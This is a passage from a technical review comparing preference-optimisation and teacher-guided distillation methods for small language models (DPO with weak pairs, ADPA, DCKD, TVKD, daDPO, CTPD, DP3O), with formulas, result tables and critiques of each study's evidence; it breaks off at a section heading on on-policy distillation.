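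In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8B model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they used an answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as chosen and one from the 1.5B model of the same family as rejected, without checking which was better. Training on these pairs raised the student's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. Pairing chosen answers from the 1.5B model with rejected answers from a 0.5B model still raised the student's average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself averaged only 45.8.

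A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain this. Let π_w(y|x) be the probability that the source of the chosen answers writes y, and π_l(y|x) the same for the source of the rejected answers. If the two sources write independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

The chosen and rejected sources affect the ideal optimum only through the ratio of their probabilities for each answer, so both can be worse than the student and still improve it. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the student gives the right one 50% of the time, the chosen source 40% and the rejected source 30%. The ratio is 0.40/0.30 for the right answer and 0.60/0.70 for the wrong one. At β = 1, the student's odds of being right therefore rise by a factor of 1.56, and its accuracy at the optimum is 61%. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.56 to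 the tenth power, about 83, and the accuracy is 99%.

Real training stops far short of that optimum. The formula also amplifies every other difference between the two sources, useful or not. Geng and colleagues showed this by counting bold section headings in answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 6 per answer. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the number to 4.4.

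They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Let α be the cosine similarity between a classifier's parameters and those of a perfect one. The useful part of the training signal is

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²)

where α_c and α_r belong to the sources of the chosen and rejected labels and α₀ to the student. A student at 0.2 gets 0.96 times the difference between the sources, and a student at 0.9 gets only 0.19 times. Weak students therefore have more to learn from the same two sources. Training helps if this signal outweighs the sources' errors that happen to reinforce the student's own. In high dimensions such errors rarely line up by chance. Language models from one family may share more errors than chance would predict, and the proof assumes a student that can represent the perfect classifier, which a 0.5B language model may be unable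 to do.

### How good do the chosen answers need to be?

Geng and colleagues reached different conclusions about chosen answers from Pan and colleagues, although both teams started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues built 21 sets of pairs from seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, but added little after that.

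Pan's team concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. Replacing a low-ranked chosen answer with the best one, while always rejecting the worst, raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. This also widened the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so they ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons where the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical. Each figure is an average of three training runs, more than most studies in this field provide.

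The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. In Pan's first experiment, improving the chosen answers added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng's average. Pan's low-ranked chosen answers may also have been worse than the student's own, and both teams find that the quality of chosen answers matters in that range.

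Even on AlpacaEval 2, the best available answers may not be necessary. The student trained on Geng's pairs, which came from 3B and 1.5B models, scored 36.1, almost the same as the 36.5 with Pan's best pairs. Geng's team used about 271,000 prompts and Pan's about 42,000, so the extra prompts may have compensated for weaker answers. For a 0.5B student, even a 3B model's answers should be much better than its own. If the levelling off holds at that size, paying for a frontier model's answers would gain little, but neither team trained a student that small.

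Pan and colleagues also report that the quality of rejected answers matters little, which seems to contradict Cai and colleagues. With the best chosen answers fixed, changing the rejected answers from high-ranked to worst raised the win rate by only 2.9 points on one set of prompts and 1.3 on another. But these rejected answers came from other models, so Pan's comparison didn't include the students' own failures, which were the poor choice in Cai's experiment. Among the smaller models that supplied rejected answers in Cai's experiment, the choice of model changed accuracy by only about 1 point. The two results agree if developers mainly need to avoid using the student's own near misses as rejected answers.

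### Mixing in the student's own answers

A modest share of on-policy answers can still help. Pan and colleagues used some of the student's own answers as rejected ones. With good chosen answers, an on-policy share of 10% raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a share of 20% raised it to 39.2%. With poor chosen answers, a 10% share added only 1.9 points. However, the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points in the runs with good chosen answers.

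In the programming experiment, replacing a quarter of the smaller model's failures with those of the original 14B model lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. That task differs from chat in that every rejected program was wrong, whereas a rejected on-policy chat answer may only be worse than the preferred one. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tianjian Li and Daniel Khashabi in which the effect of mixing also depended on the task.

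DPO behaves much like SFT when the rejected answers are all sampled from the current student. The average log-probability gradient over a policy's own samples is zero, because raising some answers' probabilities must lower others'. On average, then, lowering the probability of the student's samples has no effect at the first step, and the update only raises the probability of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, later steps add little more than a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When they generated new rejected answers during training, DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen answers.

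The cancellation occurs only when answers are sampled from the current policy and used without selection. A fixed set of verified failures meets neither condition, which may be why Cai's students could do worse with DPO than with more SFT.

### Pairs with almost no contrast

Geng's results level off once the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is large enough, but too little contrast can do harm. When a 72B Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, DPO left the 8B student worse than before, and the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour, since both answers were much better than the student's own. Pairs like these, far above the student's level but close to each other in quality, are probably the worst choice for a small model.

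Many public data sets contain pairs whose two answers are close in quality. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the two answers' ratings differed by less than 1 point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They trained an 8B Llama model on 5,000 pairs with large, medium or small differences, and results worsened as the difference shrank. Pairs with large differences probably also had better chosen answers, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the difference itself.

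MixDPO keeps the low-contrast pairs but doesn't train the model to prefer one answer over the other. It first uses DPO on pairs ordered from the largest difference to the smallest, then switches to SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 pairs that differ by less than 0.5. This makes sense for a student whose own answers are worse, because two nearly equal answers by strong models are both worth imitating. Compared with plain DPO, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to 7.7% for a 7B Mistral model.

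The gains are less consistent than Pang and colleagues claim. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO. The length correction lowered MixDPO's win rate by 22 points and DPO's by only 7, although they write that the SFT stage counteracts overly long answers. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, lowered the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

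### Moving from a weaker teacher to a stronger one

A developer could also change the source of the answers during training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, a range the other studies mostly leave out. It used SFT instead of DPO, training students on the teachers' worked solutions, so its results are evidence only about which chosen answers a small student can learn from.

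Their smallest student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, solved 41.4% of GSM8K's problems before training, while its 7B teacher solved 94.9%. They sorted the training problems by how hard the student found them. A 3B teacher supplied solutions to the easier half, then the 7B teacher did the same for the harder half. The table shows the accuracy of this schedule and the alternatives they tried, in percent, averaged over three runs.

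| Teachers | Random order | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B only | 44.9 | 45.2 | not tested |
| 7B only | 44.6 | 45.1 | not tested |
| 3B, then 7B | 46.0 | 48.2 | 45.5 |
| 7B, then 3B | not tested | 45.1 | not tested |

The stronger teacher alone was no better than the weaker one, consistent with the levelling off in Geng's experiment. The full schedule beat the same change of teachers in random order by 2.2 points, about four times the standard error estimated from run-to-run variation. On two tests of commonsense reasoning and science questions, the 0.5B student gained 3 to 4 points over ordinary training with one teacher.

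Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to difficulty and teacher strength rising together. Both reversed schedules did worse, but they changed the teacher for each problem as well as the order, giving easy problems to the 7B teacher and hard ones to the 3B teacher. A schedule that started with hard problems from the 7B teacher and ended with easy ones from the 3B teacher would reverse only the order. If it did as well as the original, a developer could choose a teacher for each problem and shuffle the data.

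The same schedule could supply the chosen answers for DPO, with a weaker model's failures as the rejected answers at every stage. Each stage would then need its own check that the chosen and rejected answers differ enough, because a 3B teacher's solutions to easy problems may be close to a smaller model's.

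## Can a stronger model guide the small one inside the loss?

In the experiments so far, the stronger model has helped only by writing or judging answers. If its weights are available, it can also supply the probability of every next token at each point in an answer. Several recent methods put these probabilities into the loss. With the most elaborate method, Gao and colleagues closed about 23% of the MT-Bench gap between a 1B student and its 8B teacher, while DPO closed about 2%. But when another team reran a simpler version of the method, it barely outperformed DPO.

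A preference label records only which of two replies is better, so it carries at most one bit of information. Suppose the small model's wrong reply about ice begins "Ice floats because it is colder". Only "colder" is wrong, but DPO pushes down the log-probability of the whole reply, and the label doesn't identify the wrong word or suggest a better one. A teacher does both if it gives "colder" a probability of 6% at that point and "less" (as in "less dense") 60%. Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so a teacher can supply over 25 million probabilities for a 200-token answer. Most are close to zero, but even a few per position add up to far more than one bit. They help only if the teacher's probabilities are better than the student's.

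### Advantage-guided distillation, step by step

Gao and colleagues call their main method ADPA (Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment). It uses two versions of the same teacher:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on the same instructions, and keep a frozen copy of the teacher, π_pre.
2. Train the teacher with DPO on the preference pairs, which gives π_dpo.
3. Have the student write one answer to each prompt.
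4. Run both teachers over the student's answers and score every candidate token at every position.
5. Train the student to favour tokens with high scores.

The score of a candidate token a is

A(s,a) = log π_dpo(a|s) − log π_pre(a|s)

where s is the prompt plus the part of the student's answer written so far. This is the log-ratio h again, but for a single token and for the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what one could expect from that situation. Gao and colleagues show that β times this log-ratio equals the advantage if DPO has brought the teacher to its ideal optimum. A real teacher trained on a few thousand pairs only approximates that.

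The student's loss for one prompt is

L = L_SFT(x,y_w) − γ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a|s_t) · A(s_t,a)

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second is the average score of the student's next token, summed over all positions in the student's own answer. γ sets the weight of this second term. The student doesn't have to try out tokens to learn their value, because the loss includes the scores of all candidate tokens at each position.

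The effect on the student is easiest to see in its logits. A training step on the second term moves the logit of token a in proportion to

π_θ(a|s) · ( A(s,a) − Ā(s) )

where Ā is the student's average score at that position. The table works this out for three candidates after "Ice floats because it is", with invented probabilities and γ = 1. The last column is for a simpler method explained below.

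| Next token | Teacher before DPO | Teacher after DPO | Score A | Student | ADPA push | DCKD push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 | 0.10 | +0.11 | +0.50 |
| lighter | 0.40 | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.30 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| colder | 0.20 | 0.06 | −1.20 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.54 |

With a step size of 1, the student's probability for "colder" falls from 0.60 to 0.49, while "lighter" rises to 0.39 and "less" rises to 0.12. Gao and colleagues write that the gradient lowers the probability of tokens with a negative score. But "lighter" gains despite its negative score, because that score is above the student's average here of −0.73.

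The best token, "less", gets a smaller push than "lighter" because the student assigns it a probability of only 10%. If that probability were 0.1%, the push would be about a hundred times weaker. ADPA therefore works best on choices between tokens that are already plausible under the student's distribution. This is a drawback when the student is much weaker than its teacher, because the student may assign almost no probability to the right word.

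By itself, the second term is highest when the student puts all its probability on the highest-scoring token, not when it matches the teacher's probabilities. A rare token whose probability in the teacher rose from 0.001 to 0.003 under DPO has a score of 1.10, well above that of "less". The fine-tuning term and a moderate γ have to keep the student from putting all its probability on such a token. When Gao and colleagues varied γ for Danube2-1.8B, a reward model's rating of the student's answers rose until γ reached 3 and then fell.

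### The simpler method: copying the teacher along both answers

Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD), also from Gao and colleagues, uses only the teacher after DPO. Its loss is

L = L_SFT(x,y_w) + α (KL_w + KL_l)

KL_w is the divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's, summed over every position in the chosen answer. KL_l is the same sum over the rejected answer. A step moves each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's, as shown in the last column of the table. The word "less" now gets the strongest upward push, which would stay strong even if the student had given that word almost no probability.

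The second divergence uses the rejected answer only as further context in which the student learns what the teacher would write next. It does not push the rejected answer down, so the loss does not compare the two answers. Gao and colleagues see this as the method's weakness and developed ADPA to correct it. They also combine the two methods in ADPA+, which trains the student with DCKD, has it write new answers, and then applies ADPA. Judging by the pushes in the table, the combination could work because DCKD can raise good tokens from very low probabilities, after which ADPA can act on them.

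### How much of the gap to the teacher closed?

The table gives MT-Bench scores for LLaMA-3.2-1B with LLaMA-3.1-8B as its teacher. The percentages show how much of the gap between the SFT score and the teacher's score each method closed.

| Method | DPO-MIX-7K | Share of gap closed | HelpSteer2 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.34 | 0% | 3.13 | 0% |
| DPO | 3.40 | 2% | 3.38 | 8% |
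| DCKD | 3.50 | 5% | 3.44 | 10% |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 18% | 3.62 | 15% |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 23% | 3.99 | 26% |
| Teacher | 6.26 | 100% | 6.38 | 100% |

(The SFT score differs between the data sets, so it apparently comes from further fine-tuning on their chosen answers. Measured from the student's original 3.29, the shares on DPO-MIX-7K would be 4% for DPO and 25% for ADPA+.)

On DPO-MIX-7K, ADPA+ leads DPO by 0.62 points, a little over twice the likely standard error for that difference. It also beat DPO for all four students on both data sets, by 0.23 to 0.79 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But the teacher's probabilities account for only part of the gain. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 3.74 on DPO-MIX-7K, more than half the distance from SFT to ADPA+, and it needs only the teacher's text.

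A judge rated the student's replies more highly after training, but the student's knowledge and reasoning improved much less. With ADPA+ on DPO-MIX-7K, the 1B student's average on the six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 42.0 to 43.0, closing about 5% of the gap to the teacher's 64.2. Its score on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 6.8% to 5.2%, although the teacher solved 48%.

### Which parts of the method matter?

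Gao and colleagues removed parts of each method in tests on the other three students, again with DPO-MIX-7K. These are the MT-Bench scores:

| Version | Danube3-500M | Danube2-1.8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCKD | 2.67 | 4.09 | 4.96 |
| DCKD, teacher trained by SFT instead of DPO | 2.46 | 3.63 | 4.60 |
| DCKD, chosen answers only | 2.60 | 4.04 | 4.68 |
| ADPA | 2.56 | 4.12 | 4.53 |
| ADPA, without the teacher from before DPO | 2.43 | 3.78 | 4.45 |

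Removing any of these parts lowered every score. Many of the drops are small enough to be noise, but the AlpacaEval comparisons also favored full ADPA. Without the pre-DPO teacher, the three students won only 32%, 37% and 46% of their comparisons against it. The teacher's preference training matters as well as its size, since a teacher fine-tuned only on the chosen answers was less useful at all three sizes.

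Another test used reinforcement learning to train students on the same log-ratios from the two teachers, but in coarser form. Students that received a log-ratio for each token they wrote won 40.0% of their comparisons with ADPA, and those that received only the total at the end of the answer won 27.7%. This fits the claim that detailed feedback helps, though the reinforcement learning runs also used a different optimiser that is harder to tune.

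The source of the contexts also matters. Danube2-1.8B had a win rate of only 30.6% against normal ADPA, which uses the student's own answers, when it learned from scores computed along the chosen answers, and 30.5% when the scores were computed along the teacher's answers. Gao and colleagues explain that a student should train in the situations it will meet when it writes for itself. But the rejected answers, which the student didn't write either, worked almost as well as its own (49.1%). Perhaps rejected answers contain mistakes like the student's, and the teachers' scores are most useful where such mistakes begin or just after them.

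The presence of a teacher is not enough. Gao and colleagues also tested three earlier losses that combine preference pairs with a teacher, and on the 1B student with DPO-MIX-7K they scored 3.21 to 3.42, about the same as DPO or worse:

- **DDPO** trains the student's reward margin to equal the teacher's, with a squared error.
- **PLaD** uses the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's as rejected.
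- **DPKD** does the same, but the teacher takes over the role of the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues trained PLaD and DPKD on the ordinary preference data instead of generated pairs, so that every method used the same pairs. This makes the comparison of losses fair, but it removes a central part of both methods, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the originals work. Even without generated pairs, DPKD scored 4.34 on Danube2-1.8B, close to ADPA+ at 4.40.

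### A rerun with a smaller advantage

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) reran ADPA as a baseline for their method, TVKD, in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the same student, teacher and two preference data sets, but used GPT-4o mini as the judge and included only the first question of each MT-Bench conversation.

| Method | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
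| SFT | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Teacher | 5.74 | 5.63 |

ADPA's lead over DPO on DPO-MIX-7K shrank from 0.48 points to 0.03, and on HelpSteer2 ADPA fell behind. With DPO-MIX-7K, DPO won 47% of its comparisons with ADPA on AlpacaEval's instructions, up from 33% in the original paper. This doesn't refute the original result, because Kwon and colleagues did not include ADPA+ and researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But it does show that ADPA's advantage depends on details of training and judging that are hard to reproduce.

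### TVKD: a teacher's value for each answer

TVKD (Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation) turns the teacher's logits into a single number at each position:

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/β )

Here Q(s,a) is the teacher's logit for token a, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as the reward to expect after writing that token. V(s) is large when many continuations look good. They score each token by the change in V that it causes. Added up over an answer, these changes cancel except for the last value and the first. The first depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two answers of a pair. The loss becomes

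L = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − α[V(x,y_w) − V(x,y_l)] )

where V(x,y) is the teacher's value at the end of answer y. This is the same idea as ODPO's offset, with the teacher supplying the score of each answer. As printed, the loss has no reference policy. Although the method starts from token-level values, the student receives one number per pair. That number changes how strongly the loss pushes the pair apart, and the two gradients g_w and g_l stay the same as in DPO.

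Kwon and colleagues use a reward-shaping theorem from Ng and colleagues (1999) to argue that adding V leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem requires V to have the same value at the end of every finished answer, but then the last term would be zero and the teacher would have no influence on the loss. If V differs between finished answers, the term can change which answers the best policy prefers, so the guarantee no longer holds.

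It is also doubtful that V measures quality. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position changes V but not the teacher's probabilities, and DPO trains only the probabilities. Kwon and colleagues report that the value-based score identified the preferred answer 25.8% of the time and log-probabilities 19.6%. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so unless they counted differently, the value-based score usually favoured the wrong answer.

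TVKD's results are nevertheless slightly better than DPO's in most tests. With a Mistral-7B teacher, the 500M student, the smallest model, gained almost nothing, scoring 3.22 with TVKD and 3.21 with DPO. A LLaMA-3.2-3B student with an 8B teacher scored 5.19 with TVKD and 5.08 with DPO. The larger leads, 0.27 and 0.21 points, come from 80 replies each and could be due to chance. Replacing V with a simple measure of confidence, the gap between the teacher's two most probable tokens, lowered the score only from 3.97 to 3.90, so the theory behind V may not be what makes the method work.

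### What changes when the teacher becomes the reference policy

A more direct way to bring in the teacher is to put it in the place of π_ref. Write D for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, with a subscript for the model: D_θ for the student in training, D_ref for its frozen starting point and D_T for the teacher. The reward margin in ordinary DPO is β(D_θ − D_ref). With the teacher as reference policy it is

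β(D_θ − D_T)

With a teacher in place of π_ref, the margin no longer starts at zero. It compares the student's preference for the chosen answer with the teacher's, so the loss depends on the distance between the two models. In the earlier ice example, DPO nearly stopped training on the pair while the student still strongly favoured its own wrong reply. Using the teacher as the reference would keep the training going.

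Using the teacher as the reference also makes the ideal policy proportional to π_T(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the teacher's distribution adjusted by the reward instead of the student's starting distribution adjusted by it. A 0.5B model may be unable to represent anything close to this policy, and the penalty no longer keeps the student near its starting policy, which it could certainly represent.

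Both kinds of reference model are frozen, so the gradient still points along g_w − g_l. The teacher's millions of probabilities enter the loss only through D_T, a single number per pair that changes the pair's weight. Likelihood displacement can therefore still occur.

Length can distort these weights. Suppose the student's average log-probability per token is −1.0 on both answers and the teacher's is −0.5. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, D_θ is −200 and D_T is −100. At β = 0.1, the margin starts at −10 and the σ factor is almost 1. If the lengths are swapped, the margin starts at +10 and the factor is almost zero. The student would therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, regardless of quality. The distortion grows with the gap between the two models.

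### daDPO keeps both reference models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, tried the teacher as the only reference policy and found it unreliable when the two models were far apart. Their own method, distribution-aware DPO, keeps the student's starting point as well. They begin with the RLHF objective and give it two penalties, β₁ for straying from π_ref and β₂ for straying from the teacher. The same derivation as for DPO then leads to

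L = −log σ( (β₁ + β₂)D_θ − β₁D_ref − β₂D_T )

With β₂ = 0 the loss is DPO, and with β₁ = 0 the teacher is the only reference policy. When both are nonzero, the loss is DPO with an offset of β₂(D_T − D_ref). The offset is large when the teacher favours the chosen answer much more than the student did at the start.

On the ice pair, D_ref is −120. Suppose the correct reply has a log-probability of −50 under the teacher and the wrong one has −90, so D_T is 40. The last two columns below show how far training must move the log-ratio difference before the σ factor drops to 0.018, and which reply is then more probable under the student.

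| β₁ | β₂ | σ factor at the start | Log-ratio difference when it reaches 0.018 | More probable reply at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (DPO) | 0.50 | 40 | Wrong, by 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 51 | Wrong, by 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 100 | Wrong, by 20 |
| 0 | 0.1 (teacher only) | 1.00 | 200 | Correct, by 80 |

When the teacher is the only reference policy, the loss requires a change five times as large as DPO does. A pair like this one then keeps almost its full gradient weight for most of training, and nothing keeps the student near its starting point, which may explain the unreliable results.

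The experiments are unusually relevant to very small models because the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 7B Qwen2.5 model was the teacher and also wrote the chosen answers. Each student wrote its own rejected answers to about 50,000 prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4o as judge, and MT-Bench scores.

| Method | 0.5B, AlpacaEval (%) | 0.5B, MT-Bench | 1.5B, AlpacaEval (%) | 1.5B, MT-Bench |
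|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 41.2 | 3.71 | 74.4 | 5.36 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 3.72 | 78.9 | 5.97 |
| DPO, teacher as only reference policy | 43.4 | 3.70 | 78.9 | 5.74 |
| daDPO | 45.1 | 3.80 | 81.5 | 6.10 |
| Teacher | 93.1 | 7.42 | 93.1 | 7.42 |

daDPO closed about 36% of the MT-Bench gap between the SFT model and the teacher for the 1.5B student, and 2% for the 0.5B student. DPO closed 30% and less than 1%, respectively. The two students come from the same family and had the same teacher and prompts, so this is better evidence that size matters than most comparisons in this field. But the 0.5B student also started further behind, and the learning rate used for both, 5×10⁻⁷, may have been too low for it.

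daDPO came first in all four columns, but its leads over DPO on AlpacaEval are 2.8 and 2.6 points, about as large as the standard error of a difference between two such scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tuned the methods unequally. They tried three values of β for DPO, and up to twelve combinations of β₁ and β₂ for daDPO. If they chose the settings by AlpacaEval score, chance alone would give twelve equally good attempts an advantage of about 1.4 points over three.

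On 300 held-out prompts, GPT-4o preferred the 1.5B student's answers to its 7B teacher's more often than the reverse, with wins exceeding losses by 14% of comparisons. However, the student scored only 60.4 on MMLU, while the teacher scored 74.2. A small model can evidently learn to write answers the judge prefers on familiar kinds of prompts without catching up in knowledge.

With daDPO, the 0.5B student did better with the 7B teacher than with the 1.5B or 32B one. The 32B teacher's own win rate was only about 2 points higher than the 7B teacher's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the 32B teacher's distribution was also further from the student's, and that its small advantage in quality didn't make up for the greater distance.

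### CTPD: teachers with a different vocabulary

DCKD and ADPA compare the probabilities of individual tokens, so the teacher and the student must split text into tokens the same way. *CTPD* (Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation; Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by cutting each answer into the shortest spans that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. If the teacher splits "icebergs" into "ice" and "bergs" and the student splits it into "iceb" and "ergs", the whole word becomes one span. Each model's log-probability for a span is the sum of the log-probabilities of its own tokens in that span.

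CTPD then uses the teacher in two ways. The fine-tuned teacher replaces π_ref, and two further versions of it decide how much each span counts. One version has gone through DPO, and the other through DPO with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Write ρ for the log-probability of a span under the first minus that under the second, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. The weights are

w = e^ρ in the chosen answer, and w = e^(−ρ) in the rejected answer

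In CTPD, the implicit reward of an answer is β times the weighted sum of its spans' log-ratios. A span that the normally trained teacher favours counts for up to 4.5 times the standard weight in a chosen answer and as little as 0.22 times in a rejected one. CTPD therefore changes what the student learns within an answer, unlike the methods that only supply an offset. If many spans have high weights in the chosen answer and low weights in the rejected one, the loss also raises the chosen answer's likelihood more strongly than it lowers the rejected answer's, which reduces the risk of likelihood displacement.

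Nguyen and colleagues justify using the teacher as the reference policy by how it weights each pair. The weighting factor is σ(β(D_T − D_θ)), so pairs that the teacher ranks correctly by a wide margin count for more, and pairs where it disagrees with the label count for less.

In the CTPD paper, LLaMA-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and tested on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The average score was 41.35 after SFT, 41.68 with DPO, 42.60 with TIS-DPO (which weights tokens without using a stronger teacher) and 43.26 with CTPD. The teacher scored 71.95, so CTPD closed about 6% of the gap between SFT and the teacher. Almost half of CTPD's gain over SFT came from TruthfulQA, and the MMLU score fell slightly. There was no chat benchmark, so these results can't be compared with the MT-Bench gains from ADPA+.

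The only test of the teacher's role as reference policy used an 8B student with a 14B teacher. The student averaged 67.42 with the teacher as reference and 65.27 with its own starting point as reference, below plain DPO's 65.64. At that size, most of the benefit seems to depend on using the teacher as reference. But the 8B student was 13 points behind its teacher before training, while the 1B student was 31 points behind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a LLaMA-3.2-1B student with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher, and using the teacher as the sole reference policy did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval (64.1% against 65.3%). It is still unclear whether the teacher makes a good reference policy for a model of 1B or less.

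### Soft labels without a stronger teacher

Part of the benefit of distillation may come from graded preferences, which don't require a stronger model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, train a separate reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy. It gives each pair a probability p that the chosen answer really is better. Their loss, DP3O, mixes this with the original label:

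L = −q log σ(M) − (1 − q) log σ(−M), where q = α + (1 − α)p

M is DPO's reward margin, and α sets how much the original label counts. The push on the pair is proportional to q − σ(M), so it stops when σ(M), the policy's confidence in the label, reaches q, and reverses beyond that. With α = 0 and β = 0.1, the push stops at a log-ratio difference of 8.5 for a pair with p = 0.7, and at 39 for a pair with p = 0.98. If the reward model favors the rejected response (p below 0.5), the push goes in the opposite direction. Like ODPO, the loss accounts for the contrast between the two responses.

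In a controlled experiment, a 7B reward model labelled the pairs in place of human judges. Pythia-2.8B reached an average win rate of 68.0% with DP3O and 63.3% with DPO. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new answers, reached 72.7% but took 2.67 hours of training instead of 1.55. With 30% of the labels flipped, win rates fell to 59.6% for DP3O, 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for iterative DPO. The same 7B model judged the final answers, so the results show how well each method recovered that model's preferences, though people might judge differently.

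In a further test, a DPO policy could memorise randomly flipped labels, but the separate reward model, built on the same network, could not. This helps to explain why the reward model's probabilities were better guides than the labels. It also suggests a control for research on teachers, which is to try a reward model no larger than the student. If that provides much of the same benefit, the teacher's greater ability isn't the reason for it. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues include this control.

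### What a developer needs

| Method | What the student receives | Extra models to train | Works across vocabularies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCKD | Next-token probabilities along both answers | Teacher with DPO | No |
| ADPA | Token scores along the student's own answers | Teacher with DPO | No |
| TVKD | One offset per pair | Teacher with DPO | Yes |
| daDPO | One offset per pair | None | Yes |
| CTPD | Span weights and a teacher reference | Teacher with DPO and with reversed DPO | Yes |
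| DP3O | One probability per pair | Reward model | Yes |

(The table leaves out the initial supervised fine-tuning. ADPA also needs the teacher's checkpoint from before DPO.)

All the methods except DP3O need the teacher's probabilities or logits for given text, and most also need to train the teacher. In practice, the teacher must have open weights, which excludes most proprietary frontier models. A developer can still use proprietary models to write chosen answers. daDPO needs only the teacher's log-probabilities for two finished answers, so it would be the easiest method to use with a service that returned them.

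The method needs only moderate computing power once the teacher is ready. Gao and colleagues run both teachers once over the student's answers and store scores for only the 50 most probable tokens at each position. For 7,000 answers of 200 tokens, that is 70 million scores per teacher, compared with about 180 billion for a full vocabulary of 128,000. This omits any token that DPO pushed out of the teacher's top 50, even though it may be one that the student most needs to avoid. They trained their smaller students on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, but the teachers needed eight A800 data-centre processors. A team that chose a small model because it lacks such hardware would have to rent it or find a suitable pair of teacher checkpoints.

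The student can also inherit the teacher's faults. ADPA's scores measure whatever DPO changed in the teacher, whether or not the change was an improvement. If DPO mainly taught the teacher to write longer answers, tokens that prolong an answer will score well. None of the AlpacaEval results for these methods on small students correct for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned teacher would limit the gains, and Kwon and colleagues did not test weak or mismatched teachers. Even a capable teacher can have harmful faults. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, training an 8B model with DPO on pairs of similar refusals more than halved its refusals of harmful requests. A student guided by that model's log-ratios would probably get positive scores for the first words of a harmful reply.

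## Is preference optimisation the right stage for closing the gap?

A developer whose teacher has open weights can skip preference pairs and train the small model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the small model generates. Alibaba's Qwen team uses this method, called on-policy distillation, for all its smaller Qwen3 models. Other options are more SFT, or reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics and code, the evidence favours distillation over reinforcement learning. It is less clear how DPO compares with on-policy distillation, because none of the studies below trains the same small model with both.

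### How on-policy distillation works

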